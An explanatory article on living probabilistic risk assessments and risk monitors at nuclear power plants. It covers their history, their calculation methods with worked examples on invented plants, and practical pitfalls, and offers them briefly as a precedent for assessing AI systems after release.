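# Living PRA and risk monitors in nuclear plant operation, and what they offer as a precedent for AI

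## What is a living PRA, and how did it grow out of one-off risk studies?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a way of estimating how often a complicated installation will have a serious accident and identifying which chains of failures would cause one. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, follow each one through the equipment and people meant to stop it, and assign a frequency or probability to every step. Nuclear engineers have used the method since the 1970s. Outside the US they mostly call it probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which is why many titles in the field use that abbreviation.

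Probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) began as one-off studies that a team wrote up and handed over. A living PRA is one that the plant's staff update as they modify the plant, run it and learn more about it. A risk monitor is a program that uses this model to display the plant's risk in its present condition or a planned one, such as when a pump will be out for repair. AI developers have a related difficulty, since they assess a system before release and then keep changing both the system and the setting in which people use it, so the nuclear experience is worth examining as a precedent.

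### The parts of a PRA

Every PRA starts from a list of initiating events, the mishaps that disrupt normal operation and require the safety systems to respond. *Modelling and data prerequisites for specific applications of PSA* (1994), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), calls for a list broad enough to exercise every safety function. The list should include disturbances of normal operation, losses of reactor coolant, and failures of support systems such as the electricity supply, which can start an accident and weaken the defences against it at the same time.

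For each initiating event, the analysts draw an event tree. The tree branches at every safety system or human action that could stop the accident, with one branch for success and one for failure, and each path ends in either a safe plant or a damaged core. To find out how likely a system is to fail, the analysts draw a fault tree, which traces the failure of the whole system down to the human errors and faults in single pumps, valves and breakers that could cause it, joined by "and" and "or".

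The following example uses an imaginary plant, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The initiating event is a loss of the outside electricity grid, which happens once in fifty years, or 0.02 times a year. The reactor shuts down, but the fuel keeps giving off heat and the cooling pumps need power. The plant has two emergency diesel generators, A and B, and either one is enough. If neither runs, a pump driven by the plant's own steam can carry the heat away until the grid comes back. The event tree therefore branches twice, first on whether the diesels supply power and then, if they don't, on whether the steam pump works. Core damage occurs only on the path where both diesels and the steam pump fail.

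The fault tree for the diesels shows how both can be unavailable at once. Each diesel fails 3 per cent of the times it is called on and is out of service for maintenance 1 per cent of the year, or about 88 hours. The plant's rules forbid maintenance on both at once. A single shared fault, such as contaminated fuel, can also disable both (0.1 per cent), which engineers call a common-cause failure. The steam pump fails one time in ten.

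A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident but would leave the core intact if any one failure were removed. The imaginary plant has four such sets.

| What happens after the grid is lost | Calculation | Core damage accidents per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| A fails, B fails, steam pump fails | 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1 | 1.8 |
| A in maintenance, B fails, steam pump fails | 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.03 × 0.1 | 0.6 |
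| B in maintenance, A fails, steam pump fails | 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.03 × 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Shared fault disables A and B, steam pump fails | 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Total | | 5.0 |

The total is the plant's core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of core damage accidents per reactor-year. A real PRA adds up thousands of cut sets from many initiating events in the same way.

Core damage does not always harm people off site, because the reactor usually stands in a containment building designed to hold radioactive material in. A separate measure, the large early release frequency (LERF), covers only accidents in which a large release happens before people nearby can be protected. If the imaginary plant's containment failed early and badly in one core damage accident out of twenty, its LERF would be 0.25 per million reactor-years. Analysts usually divide a PRA into levels. According to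 a paper by Stephen Floyd of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, for the NEA's *Safety Performance Indicators* (2002), level 1 gives the core damage frequency, and level 2 gives the frequency of containment failure and the composition of the release. Level 3 estimates the consequences for people and land.

### Why a one-off study is no help to a shift manager

Suppose mechanics at the imaginary plant have taken diesel A apart for an overhaul, and the steam pump needs a new seal. The person in charge of the shift must decide whether to take the pump out of service today or leave that job for later.

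The existing study's figure of 5 per million reactor-years is a correct yearly average, but it is no use for this purpose because it doesn't match the plant's risk at any moment of the year. The analysts spread each diesel's 88 hours of maintenance over the whole year, as a 1 per cent chance of finding it out of service, but at any given time a diesel is either available or not. When everything is available, the two maintenance rows drop out of the table and the risk is 3.8 per million. When diesel A is out for maintenance, only diesel B and the steam pump are left, and the risk is 62 per million (0.02 × 0.031 × 0.1, where 0.031 covers B failing by itself or from the shared fault). The plant spends about 98 per cent of the year with both diesels available and 2 per cent with one out for maintenance, which gives a weighted mean of about 5.

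The gap is even wider in the case the shift manager asked about. Removing the steam pump while both diesels are available would raise the plant's risk to 38 per million, but removing it while diesel A is taken apart would raise it to 620 per million. That is more than 160 times the figure for the intact plant and far more than the sum of the two single outages would suggest. A PRA multiplies the failure probabilities of equipment that serves as backup for other equipment, so the combination of outages matters more than the individual outages, and a yearly average hides these combinations.

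A one-off study also goes out of date. It describes the plant as it was when the analysts stopped collecting drawings and data. The IAEA's *Living probabilistic safety assessment (LPSA)* (1999) points out that plants then change physically, in their procedures and in their organisation, and that engineers understand them differently as operating experience, data and models improve. If the owners of the imaginary plant find from ten years of test records that their diesels fail 5 per cent of the time and not 3, every figure in the table is out of date, including the total, except the one for the shared fault. Nobody could tell this from the bound volumes.

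Many early studies also made simplifications that did little harm at first but caused considerable problems later. Computers were slow, so analysts reduced the models to a size they could run. The IAEA also lists omissions that specialists no longer accept, such as leaving out common-cause failures or human errors made before the accident (for example, a valve left shut after a test). In the imaginary plant, an analyst who left out the common-cause row would miss two fifths of the total.

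One of the IAEA's examples shows how a shortcut that is harmless for one use of a PRA can mislead in another. Some pressurised water reactors have three coolant loops, each with a steam generator, a large heat exchanger in which reactor water boils a separate supply of water for the turbine. A leak can start in any of the three generators. To save work, analysts commonly assign the whole leak frequency to one generator and none to the other two. The plant's total risk comes out about right, but the chosen generator appears three times as likely to leak as it is, and the other two appear never to leak. This distorts any ranking of which equipment matters most, so the shortcut is acceptable for estimating the plant's overall risk but not for deciding which loop to work on.

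The IAEA's visiting review teams found similar problems in one national study after another, and the IAEA collected the lessons in its 1994 guide. Some analysts had grouped several components into a single item, which kept the model small but made it impossible to study the maintenance or test interval of any one component. Others had left out whole systems that they had judged in advance to be unimportant. Pessimistic assumptions, which engineers often make out of caution, also caused problems, because a large pessimistic estimate in one place can hide a real weakness in another.

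The first studies were still useful, because their purpose was mostly to find weak points in the design and written procedures. The IAEA judged that, for this purpose, uncertainty in the numbers usually did not undermine the engineering lessons. If a PRA shows that one cooling-water pipe serves every emergency pump, the owner should address that weakness whether the CDF is 5 per million or 50. A decision about today's maintenance depends much more on the model, because it compares one condition of the plant with another and the model has to be right about both.

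### What makes a PRA "living"

Most later writers start from the IAEA's definition of a living PRA. Under that definition, the plant's analysts must update the PRA "as necessary to reflect the current design and operational features". They must also document it so that each aspect of the model can be traced directly to existing plant information, plant documents or, where neither exists, their stated assumptions.

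The second half of that definition is easy to overlook, but updating the model depends on it. A one-off study might state in an appendix, without explanation, that a diesel fails 3 per cent of the times it is called on. A living PRA has a file showing how many starts the analysts counted, over which years and at which plants, and another identifying the drawing of the fuel tank that both diesels share. When someone alters the tank, an analyst can find every place in the model that depends on it. Without the files, the analyst has to guess what a predecessor had in mind and ends up rebuilding the model instead of updating it.

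The IAEA considered documentation so important that it counted the computer model and its documentation together as the living PRA. It recommended a written procedure for each task, so that analysts who join later build their part in the same way, and a database that cross-references every document used in the study or produced by it. The analysis files should be complete enough for any analyst who knows the kind of task to recreate or modify that part of the model, and the plant should keep them under document control throughout its life. Analysts must also write down information that never appears on a drawing, which they learn by walking through the plant, interviewing staff and watching crews on a training simulator.

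A living PRA must also come with a statement of what it leaves out. Its scope depends on which radioactive material it covers (the reactor core alone, or the spent fuel as well), which initiating events (equipment failures only, or also fires, floods and earthquakes), which operating modes (full power only, or also start-up and refuelling) and which of the three levels. The IAEA advised utilities to widen the scope step by step and to keep the intended uses in mind from the start. In the early 1990s most models covered only full power, and the agency's 1994 guide did not cover the other modes because so few PRAs of them existed.

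Plant staff may see a PRA as too complex, remote from the running of the plant, open to manipulation by specialists, or another regulatory burden. The IAEA concluded that a living PRA succeeds only with the full commitment of the plant's management and personnel, because a model built without them tends to become a tool for researchers and regulators. That conclusion seems to rest more on the experience of the IAEA's expert contributors than on a survey, but it makes sense because operators and maintenance crews are the people who know what has changed in the plant.

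### How a risk monitor differs from the model behind it

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, published a pair of short papers in 2005. *Living PSA and its Use in the Nuclear Safety Decision-making Process* covers the living PRA itself, and the other paper covers the risk monitor. The NEA's *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers* describes the risk monitor as one specific application of a living PRA, which operators and regulators use to get risk information for decisions about safe operation. Each paper presents the consensus of risk analysts and experts in the member countries, so the wording has some standing in the profession.

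Six years earlier, the IAEA had described the monitor more specifically as "a plant specific real-time analysis tool" for finding the instantaneous risk from the actual status of systems and components. In the imaginary plant, the shift manager would use this program to mark diesel A as out of service and would see the calculated risk rise from 3.8 to 62.

A living PRA is a maintained model, and a risk monitor is a tool that runs on it. A plant can have a living PRA without a monitor and use the model to judge design changes or plan operator training, but a sound monitor requires a living PRA. The IAEA distinguished between reconfiguring a monitor and updating it. Staff *reconfigure* the monitor every day, or every hour if need be, when they enter that a pump, for example, has gone out of service or come back. Analysts *update* it much less often, when the plant's design, the data or the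 modelling methods have changed, and they should do so at the same intervals as they update the living PRA. If a shift crew reconfigures the monitor perfectly but the updates lapse, it will go on showing precise figures based on an outdated model of the plant.

An article in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes what a risk monitor contains. It promotes one vendor's product, RiskWatcher, but its description applies more widely. The monitor contains the fault trees and event trees of a PRA, usually at level 1, and an algorithm that generates the minimal cut sets. Staff, or a link to the plant's own computers, enter which trains of equipment are running, which components are out of service, when the last tests took place and whether outside conditions have changed, for example because a storm threatens the grid. The display shows the present risk as a number and a colour,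 a curve of the risk over time, and further curves for "what if" schedules. The article also argues for a single model on practical grounds, because someone would have to keep two models up to date if the monitor had its own. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), who work for a Chinese plant operator and for the vendor of RiskWatcher, describe the same arrangement in present-day use. The software reads the state of the plant from its information systems, which triggers a new calculation of CDF and LERF with the living PRA.

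A nuclear station can come to rely on its risk monitor beyond the scope of the underlying PRA. In August 2022, inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) visited Heysham 2, a gas-cooled station on the Lancashire coast, to look at its monitor, the Essential Systems Outage Program (ESOP). Their inspection record, ONR's *Heysham 2* (2022), gives the station a green rating. The users were experienced and confident, and ESOP was integral to day-to-day operation. The software had known faults, which staff worked around, but the inspectors judged it adequate for current purposes. They also raised a formal issue about discrepancies between the plant states in which the station's arrangements relied on ESOP and the scope of the PRA. This is one inspection of one station, but it illustrates why the statement of scope belongs in the definition.

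### One word, several practices

The IAEA's phrase "as necessary" sets no interval, and practitioners have interpreted it in different ways. In April 2013 the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority and the Nordic PSA Group held a meeting in Stockholm for plant owners, regulators, consultants and researchers, and devoted its last day to what a living PRA is. Nyman, Hellström and Olofsson (2014), in *Experiences gained from a Living PSA workshop*, reported that both the meaning of the term and daily practice differed between the Nordic countries, the rest of Europe and the US.

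Countries differed most clearly in how often owners updated the PRA. In many countries, owners updated it only for the periodic safety review, a broad re-examination of the plant every eight to ten years. Participants commonly saw intervals of four to six years, but most thought an official update should come every two to four years, with the regulator kept informed of interim versions. Regulators' reviews of the models varied just as much. Some regulators did not review them, others reviewed them in great detail, and in some cases a regulator built its own PRA in parallel to check the owner's. In some countries, owners did not have to report their PRAs to the regulator.

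The workshop's conclusions are partly the Swedish regulator's own reading of one day's discussion, and the update intervals are what participants recalled about their own and other countries, not survey results. Still, the disagreement is hard to dismiss, because people who worked with these models for a living could not agree on what a living PRA required. An owner who updates every ten years and one who updates every two can both say they have one. Participants found the IAEA's 1999 report too old and too general to settle such matters. Nyman and colleagues took the eight-to-ten-year cycle as a sign that owners and regulators made little use of the model. Participants recommended using the models more, because they thought models improve when people rely on them.

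### From the first monitors to more than a hundred

Most accounts of PRA begin with the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. In 1982 the NEA set up a working group on risk assessment, which initially worked on basic methods and their application in the first PRAs. In 1994 the IAEA described the previous ten years as a period of remarkable growth. By then, almost every country that ran or was building nuclear plants had a national programme of plant-specific PRAs, and several required one for licensing. The fastest-growing use of PRAs was to support plant operation.

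The NEA dates the first working risk monitors to 1988, and Heysham 2 had one of them. The station was brand new. In January of that year the government told Parliament that the station's reactors were fuelled and that the operator was waiting for the inspectorate's consent to raise power (Hansard, 1988). The station therefore had a monitor almost from the start, before staff had got used to working another way. Three years later B. E. Horne published a paper on how the station used probabilistic methods to plan when essential equipment could be out for maintenance and testing, and monitors have been used for this ever since.

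In the US, the regulator took the decisive step in the same year. In Generic Letter 88-20, the NRC asked plant owners to search their plants for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. Floyd recounts in the NEA volume that the US plants responded by committing to produce plant-specific PRAs. The NRC had not asked for living models, but as a result of its letter every US site acquired a model of its own plant during the 1990s. Shift managers need such a model to assess their own equipment, such as a second diesel generator, because a model of another plant of the same type is of little use for this.

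Two American programs, Safety Monitor and Equipment Out of Service (EOOS), became the standard tools. The San Onofre plant in California used Safety Monitor. EOOS came from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US utilities. In a later report, EPRI described them as the two platforms on which a plant could build a "trip monitor", a related tool that estimates whether a maintenance job is likely to cause an unplanned shutdown. By then, EPRI wrote, risk monitors were in use "throughout the nuclear industry". Other software was developed for the weeks when a reactor is shut down for refuelling.

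Meanwhile, international bodies were turning scattered practice into a concept. In 1992 an NEA expert group published a report on living PRA for plant management, edited by M. V. Bonaca, and the IAEA based its account of living PRA programmes on it. The IAEA noted that countries had implemented such programmes to different extents. Kafka (1997), in *Living PSA-Risk Monitoring*, called living PRAs and risk monitoring the fastest-growing application of PRA. The IAEA's definition followed in 1999. In 2004 the IAEA and the NEA's risk group jointly produced a state-of-the-art report on monitors alone, which the NEA lists as *Risk Monitors*.

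Living PRA depended on computing power as well as plant-specific models. A team that runs a PRA once can leave the calculation running overnight, but a control room cannot wait that long. As late as 1994 the IAEA warned that online use needs much shorter response times than a desk study, and that efficient tools did not yet exist for some of the applications in its guide. Faster computers removed much of the reason for cutting models down, and made the calculation available to the people planning the work as well as to analysts.

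Once models and computers had made risk monitors possible, plants had a financial reason to want them. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, and overhauling a diesel or a pump while the plant is running shortens the refuelling outage and leaves less work to crowd into it. But the reactor then runs for some hours or days with part of its protection missing, which somebody has to justify. This question arose even before the first monitors. The IAEA reference list includes a 1987 study of preventive maintenance during power operation at Forsmark 2 in Sweden. The old operating rules gave limited help. The IAEA observed that regulators had written them without any systematic calculation of risk, and that many could be changed to improve safety, reduce the burden on the plant, or both. Floyd argued in 2000 that some US requirements took far more effort than their safety benefit warranted.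 He spoke for the companies that bore the cost, but the NRC had started a programme in 1984 to remove such requirements.

Monitors therefore appealed to plants for two reasons from the beginning. Planners could see and avoid risky combinations of equipment outages, such as having the diesel and the steam pump out of service together, and owners could justify doing more maintenance while the reactor was running by pointing to a calculated risk figure. In the US, a federal regulation called the Maintenance Rule later required plants to assess the risk before such work.

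By the end of 2003 the NEA counted more than 110 risk monitors in operation worldwide, and it expected over 150 once those in development were in service. The world then had roughly 440 power reactors, so perhaps a quarter of them had a monitor, though this is a rough estimate because one monitor can serve more than one reactor. The count includes monitors that were rarely used as well as those that planners consulted before every job.

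## How does a risk monitor calculate the risk of the plant as it stands today?

A risk monitor calculates today's risk by changing the plant's PRA to match the current state of its equipment and solving it again. According to Weglian's *Configuration Risk Management* (2026), staff record what is out of service, and the software finds the parts of the fault trees that represent that equipment, changes their values, recalculates, and displays the result. Weglian manages Phoenix, EPRI's current risk monitor, and names Paragon and RiskWatcher as other examples.

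Engineers call the state of the plant at a given time its configuration. The term covers what is in service, how the systems are connected, the operating mode, and surrounding conditions such as the weather.

### From a work order to the fault tree

The smallest faults in a fault tree are its basic events, such as "diesel A fails to start" or "valve 12 sticks shut". Maintenance planners work with job numbers and equipment tags, so a monitor needs a table that links these to basic events. *Implementation of Risk Monitor at a U.S. Nuclear Power Plant* (Moreno, Tirsun and Trull, 2019) describes such a table at a two-reactor site that uses EOOS software. The user adds to a list of active items, which can include components, system line-ups, weather conditions and tests. The software then uses a mapping database to look up which basic events to change for each item.

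Building that table takes judgement. If a planner enters a small pump that cools a diesel's engine as out of service, the loss propagates up the fault tree until the whole diesel counts as failed. If the PRA groups several components into one item, the analysts must either split it or accept that work on one component will remove all of them from the model.

The software sets a basic event to TRUE when the failure is certain, such as when mechanics have taken a diesel generator apart, and to FALSE when the failure can't happen, such as a failure to start for a pump that is already running. It can also assign the event a new probability or frequency, for example when a storm makes the loss of the outside grid more likely.

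Staff must also decide what counts as out of service. Plant rules can class a component as inoperable even though it would still do its job in an accident. The site that Moreno and colleagues describe may treat such a component as available in the risk calculation. It may do the same for equipment that an operator could quickly return to service, but only if the operator is in the control room or stationed at the equipment for that purpose, the steps are few and in a written procedure, and the task requires no diagnosis or repair.

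### The calculation on an invented plant

This example uses an invented plant that is simpler than the earlier one because it has no steam-driven pump. It loses the outside grid 0.03 times a year on average. Each of its two diesels fails independently with probability 0.05, and a common cause disables both with probability 0.001. If neither diesel runs, the crew fails to recover power in time with probability 0.1. All other accident sequences together add 10 core damage accidents per million reactor-years.

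| | Both diesels available | Diesel A out of service |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of the grid per year | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Probability that neither diesel runs | 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.0035 | 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.051 |
| Probability that power does not return in time | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Core damage after loss of the grid, per million reactor-years | 10.5 | 153 |
| Core damage from all other sequences, per million reactor-years | 10 | 10 |
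| CDF per million reactor-years | 20.5 | 163 |
| The same CDF in scientific notation, per year | 2.05 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.63 × 10⁻⁴ |

Removing one diesel raises the CDF from the baseline of 20.5 to 163 per million reactor-years, an increase to about 8 times the baseline. The incremental CDF is the CDF in the present configuration minus the baseline CDF, here 142.5 per million reactor-years.

The incremental CDF is a rate, so it is the same whether the diesel is out for an hour or a month. To account for time, analysts multiply it by the length of the outage in years, which gives the incremental core damage probability (ICDP). If diesel A is out for 72 hours, the ICDP is 142.5 per million × 72/8,760, or about 1.2 in a million (1.2 × 10⁻⁶). A two-week outage would give about 5.5 in a million. If the configuration changes during the outage, the analyst calculates each period separately and adds the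 results.

Many displays instead show the ratio of the present CDF to the baseline. A ratio is easy to read, but it can mislead because it depends on risks that have nothing to do with the diesel. If the owner improves the plant so that the other sequences contribute 2 per million instead of 10, losing diesel A multiplies the CDF by 12 instead of 8, although the plant is safer than before with or without the diesel. If cautious analysts had instead overestimated the other sequences at 40 per million, the ratio would be less than 4, and the same outage would look mild. The incremental CDF is 142.5 per million in all three cases.

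### Why the baseline leaves out maintenance

A PRA for long-term planning includes the average time that each component spends in maintenance. In *Safety Evaluation by Living Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, Johanson and Holmberg (1994) paired long-term safety planning with a "nominal" measure of risk, and the planning of tests and maintenance with an "instantaneous" one. Before a risk monitor can use the PRA, analysts have to remove the average maintenance, which leaves a zero-maintenance model in which no component is out for test or maintenance until someone enters it as out. At the site that Moreno and colleagues describe, analysts set every test and maintenance event to zero. They also zero the events that represent system line-ups, because the user will supply the actual line-ups.

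If average maintenance stays in the baseline, the monitor understates the increase in risk from taking equipment out of service. Suppose each diesel at the invented plant is in maintenance for 2 per cent of the year, and never both at once. The yearly average CDF is then 26.2 per million. Against that baseline, losing diesel A appears to raise the CDF sixfold instead of eightfold, and the incremental CDF drops from 142.5 to 136.8 per million.

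That error is modest for a large outage, but it can completely hide the effect of a small one. If work on a pump raised the CDF from 20.5 to 25, comparing 25 with the average of 26.2 would make it seem that the work had made the plant safer.

Average maintenance also distorts the figure for the current configuration, but this error has the opposite effect. With diesel A out for maintenance, the model would still include a 2 per cent chance that diesel B was out too, which the plant's rules forbid. The model would then give a CDF of 223 per million instead of 163. The two errors don't reliably cancel, so analysts need to remove the averages from both figures before subtracting.

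Removing them is only part of the conversion. *Development and Application of an Operational Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, which covers the work at Ontario Power Generation in Canada, calls the wider process "operationalizing" the PRA. This process also includes developing the monitor and setting up the procedures and governance for its use.

### Solving the model again or reusing old answers

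The invented plant has few enough sequences to recalculate by hand, but a real plant's fault trees contain far too many combinations of failures to list. Weglian's *Cut Set Analysis* (2026), a companion tutorial, explains that software cannot generate every minimal cut set of a complicated tree, so it truncates the list by discarding cut sets whose frequency falls below a chosen cutoff.

Truncation barely affects the yearly average if the cutoff is low enough, but it can cause large errors once equipment is out of service. Suppose the invented plant has a very reliable valve that fails one time in 10,000, and that the only important cut set containing it has a frequency of 0.0009 per million reactor-years. With a cutoff of 0.001 per million, the software discards this cut set, and the total barely changes. Then mechanics take the valve out for repair. Its failure is now certain, so the true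 frequency of the cut set rises 10,000 times, to 9 per million, which is almost half of the plant's baseline CDF. A monitor that works from the stored list would show no change, because the valve is no longer on it.

This problem is most likely to affect very reliable equipment, because its low failure probability pushed the cut sets below the cutoff. Weglian advises that analysts may need to solve the model again with the event's probability set to 1.0, especially for low-probability events. The software then applies the cutoff to frequencies that already reflect the outage, so it keeps the cut set with the valve.

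Stored cut sets can also become redundant when a component is out of service, and they then need to be removed. Weglian's example tree has basic events A to F and five minimal cut sets: A, B·E, C·D·F, C·D·E and B·C·F. If component E is out of service, B alone can cause the failure, as can C and D together. B·C·F and C·D·F are then redundant, because each contains one of these smaller sets. Software that keeps them will count some failures twice.

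Some double counting remains even after that. Programs usually combine cut sets using a shortcut called the minimal cut set upper bound, which treats them as independent. Weglian describes the resulting error as very small when failure probabilities are below one in a thousand. It can become significant when events with probabilities above 0.1 appear in many cut sets. For example, if two cut sets share an operator error, each also contains a different valve failure, and all three events have a probability of 0.5, the shortcut gives 0.44 instead of the exact 0.375. Equipment outages tend to increase this error because they remove the reliable items from the cut sets and leave the less reliable ones.

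Nuclear Engineering International gave another reason not to run a risk monitor from a stored list. The list comes from the baseline calculation, so it may lack scenarios that matter once the plant changes its operating mode. The same article said a monitor must also calculate very fast. These requirements conflict because solving the whole model takes longer than adding up a list. RiskWatcher's designers dealt with this by converting the PRA beforehand into a form the monitor can process faster. Speed is still a concern, and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, lists it first among the problems with existing PRA tools.

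Plants can also calculate the risk of some configurations in advance. Procedures at the site in Moreno and colleagues' paper include a matrix of configurations that the analysts have already assessed. Such a matrix is quick to use and easy to check, but it can't cover every configuration. A hundred components give 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, so the plant will eventually be in a configuration that nobody has assessed.

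### Line-ups, storms and work in the switchyard

A plant's risk can change while every component stays in service. Many systems have two trains that take turns, with one running and the other on standby. Engineers call the current arrangement the alignment. A yearly PRA can assume that each train runs half the time. A monitor has to account for which train is running now, because the running pump needs no start signal and losing it may start an accident. In the fault tree, analysts represent the alignment with switches called house events, each set to TRUE or FALSE.

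Weather and the state of the grid mostly affect the initiating events. Moreno and colleagues cite severe weather, which can cut the plant off from the grid, and maintenance that might accidentally trip the reactor or turbine. Their site's analysts also look for planned work in the switchyard, where the plant connects to the grid. Cold can also create new ways for equipment to fail. Weglian mentions frozen sensing lines, the thin pipes that connect instruments to the systems they measure.

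Suppose a storm makes the loss of the grid ten times as likely at the invented plant, raising its frequency from 0.03 to 0.3 a year while the storm lasts. With both diesels available, the CDF rises from 20.5 to 115 per million. With diesel A out, it rises from 163 to 1,540, which is 75 times the baseline. If the storm lasts for 6 of the 72 hours that diesel A is out, those 6 hours contribute nearly as much to the ICDP as the other 66 combined.

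| Period | Hours | Incremental CDF, per million reactor-years | ICDP, in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel A out, ordinary weather | 66 | 142.5 | 1.07 |
| Diesel A out, storm | 6 | 1,519.5 | 1.04 |
| Whole outage | 72 | | 2.11 |

Even this probably understates the risk, because the example leaves the chance of restoring power unchanged, and a storm that brings down power lines also makes them harder to repair. The factor of ten is also invented. At a real plant someone has to choose it, and it deserves as much scrutiny as the failure rates.

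A monitor can only represent the hazards that its PRA contains. The EOOS models at the site Moreno and colleagues describe covered internal events and treated fire qualitatively, but left out external hazards such as high winds and floods. A storm could enter the calculation as a higher chance of losing the grid, but the models could not represent wind damage to the plant's own buildings or equipment.

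### When a diesel fails and nobody knows why

The figure of 163 per million applies when mechanics have taken diesel A out on purpose, so its absence is no evidence about diesel B's condition. But if diesel A stops during a test for unknown reasons, the cause might be something that also affects diesel B, such as bad fuel or a mistake the same crew made on both machines.

On the figures above, 50 of every 51 failures of diesel A affect only that diesel, and the other has a cause that disables both. So when diesel A fails, there is a 1 in 51 chance, about 2 per cent, that diesel B has failed too. If it hasn't, it still has its ordinary 5 per cent chance of failing when the crew needs it. Together these give a probability of about 0.069 that diesel B is unavailable when needed, instead of 0.051. The CDF becomes 216 per million, a third higher than for planned maintenance, although the same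 diesel is out in both cases.

The CDF now depends on what the mechanics find. If they trace the fault to a part that broke only in diesel A, the CDF returns to 163 per million. If they find contaminated fuel in both tanks, diesel B also has to count as failed, and the CDF rises to 3,010, almost 150 times the baseline. A monitor that lets the user mark a diesel only as "in" or "out" gives 163 for both planned maintenance and an unexplained failure. Somebody has to notice the difference and enter it, or the analysts have to build the option into the monitor beforehand.

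The weakest number in this calculation is the chance of a common cause, because such events are rare and analysts can differ over how to classify them. Analysts often express this chance with an alpha factor, the share of failure events in a group of similar components that disable more than one of them. *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) gives the current US industry value for a pair of diesels that fail while running as 0.0138, or about one event in 72. The invented plant's value of about one in 100 is therefore plausible. Bui and colleagues add that the industry figures are generic and slow to reflect new equipment or better maintenance at a particular plant.

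### What to restore first and what to protect

A shift manager who sees the CDF rise to 163 per million needs to know what to do about it. Risk monitors help by calculating importance measures, which compare the present CDF with what it would be if one item changed. According to Weglian, a monitor can rank unavailable items by how much restoring them would reduce the risk, and available items by how much losing them would increase it. It can also show which operator actions and initiating events matter most at the moment.

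As an example of the first ranking, suppose that a pump is out at the same time as diesel A, and that the pump's absence raises the contribution of the other sequences from 10 to 40 per million. The CDF is then 193 per million. Returning the diesel to service would lower it to 50.5, while returning the pump would lower it only to 163, so the diesel should come first if both jobs take equally long. The ranking doesn't account for repair time, however, and if the pump needs an hour and the diesel a week, the crew may sensibly finish the pump as well.

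For equipment that is still available, analysts use the risk achievement worth (RAW), which is the CDF with the item failed divided by the present CDF. When both diesels are available, the RAW of diesel B is 163/20.5, or about 8. When diesel A is out and the pump is back in service, it is 3,010/163, or about 18. Protecting diesel B then matters most, so the crew should postpone any test or nearby work that could disable it.

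Weglian points out that making a component more reliable does not lower its RAW, because the measure assumes that the component has already failed. To lower it, the plant needs another way to do the same job, such as a portable generator that could take over from diesel B or a practised procedure for restoring power by hand.

The Fussell-Vesely importance instead measures the fraction of the present risk that involves a particular failure. At the invented plant, independent failure of diesel B accounts for 37 per cent of the CDF when both diesels are available and for 92 per cent when diesel A is out. The monitor therefore has to calculate both measures for the present configuration. A ranking from the yearly PRA shows which equipment matters in general, so it can be a poor guide for the crew when a particular diesel is out.

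Phoenix puts these results on one screen. A panel lists everything that affects the present risk, including unavailable components and, if the plant chooses, alignments and weather. One set of dials shows the instantaneous risk, for example as a ratio to the baseline, and another shows the risk accumulated over time. A status panel uses red for a system that has failed and yellow or orange for one that has lost part of its capability. The risk itself also gets a colour, which corresponds to the action that the plant's procedures require of staff.

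Phoenix can also display decision trees that use no probabilities. They count how many ways remain to perform a safety function, and they are especially useful when the reactor is shut down. They give the staff a check on the calculated CDF, because a configuration can have a low CDF and still leave only one working pump for an essential task.

### What "online" means

Nuclear engineers call maintenance "online" when they do it while the reactor is producing power. An "online" risk monitor usually means one that lets planners and operators get a new result whenever they enter a change, not one connected to sensors in the plant.

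People usually enter the data by hand. At the site in Moreno and colleagues' paper, coordinators enter the planned work weeks ahead, and the control room crew reviews the assessment at the start of each shift. If something breaks, the senior operator in the control room enters the failure and reads the new risk. The site's two reactors have separate models that don't exchange data, so when a system that serves both is out, someone has to enter the outage in both models.

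If staff forget to enter a change in the plant's configuration, the monitor keeps calculating the risk of the old configuration. This problem is separate from an outdated PRA, and better failure data would not fix it.

*Review on the Application of Living PSA in Nuclear Power* (2024) describes four stages in the development of these tools. The first tools worked offline on assumed configurations. Those in the second stage calculated the instantaneous risk, but operators had to enter changes periodically by hand. Third-stage tools also account for the time since staff last inspected each redundant component, though operators still update the configuration. The fourth stage, which a researcher proposed in 2020, would update the model fully automatically.

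Automatic feeds from a plant's records do exist. Sanmen, a nuclear station in China, had so much information in its work-order system that copying it into the monitor by hand was nearly impossible. *A risk monitor tool for transferring plant logs* (Xia, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that reads the work orders and passes them to RiskWatcher at a set interval, such as every hour. The arrangement Chen and colleagues describe works much the same way.

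Contradictory work orders are the main difficulty. Xia and colleagues give the example of three orders that take the same component out from the 1st to the 15th of the month, from the 3rd to the 8th, and from the 5th to the 18th. One rule uses the earliest start and the latest finish, so the monitor shows the component as out from the 1st to the 18th. Another uses the latest start and the earliest finish, so the component is out only from the 5th to the 8th. The choice of rule changes the calculated ICDP more than fivefold. For ordinary removals and returns, the program defaults to the first rule, which is the cautious one. When Sanmen used the program to plan an overhaul, it found 40 conflicts.

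Xia and colleagues work for the station and for the company that supplied RiskWatcher at the time. They call the tool very efficient but don't report how much time it saved or how many errors it prevented. The tool also transfers only what people have written down, so an hourly import of work orders won't reveal a valve left in the wrong position if nobody recorded it.

Data from the plant's own instruments could confirm that a system is running or show that it may be out of service. *Technologies for Detecting Interactions between Current Plant Configuration States and Component Manipulations* (St. Germain, Hugo and colleagues, 2017) notes that the plant computer may hold valve positions, pump data and flow rates. The paper is about refuelling outages, where experts mostly checked the status of systems with checklists and their own knowledge.

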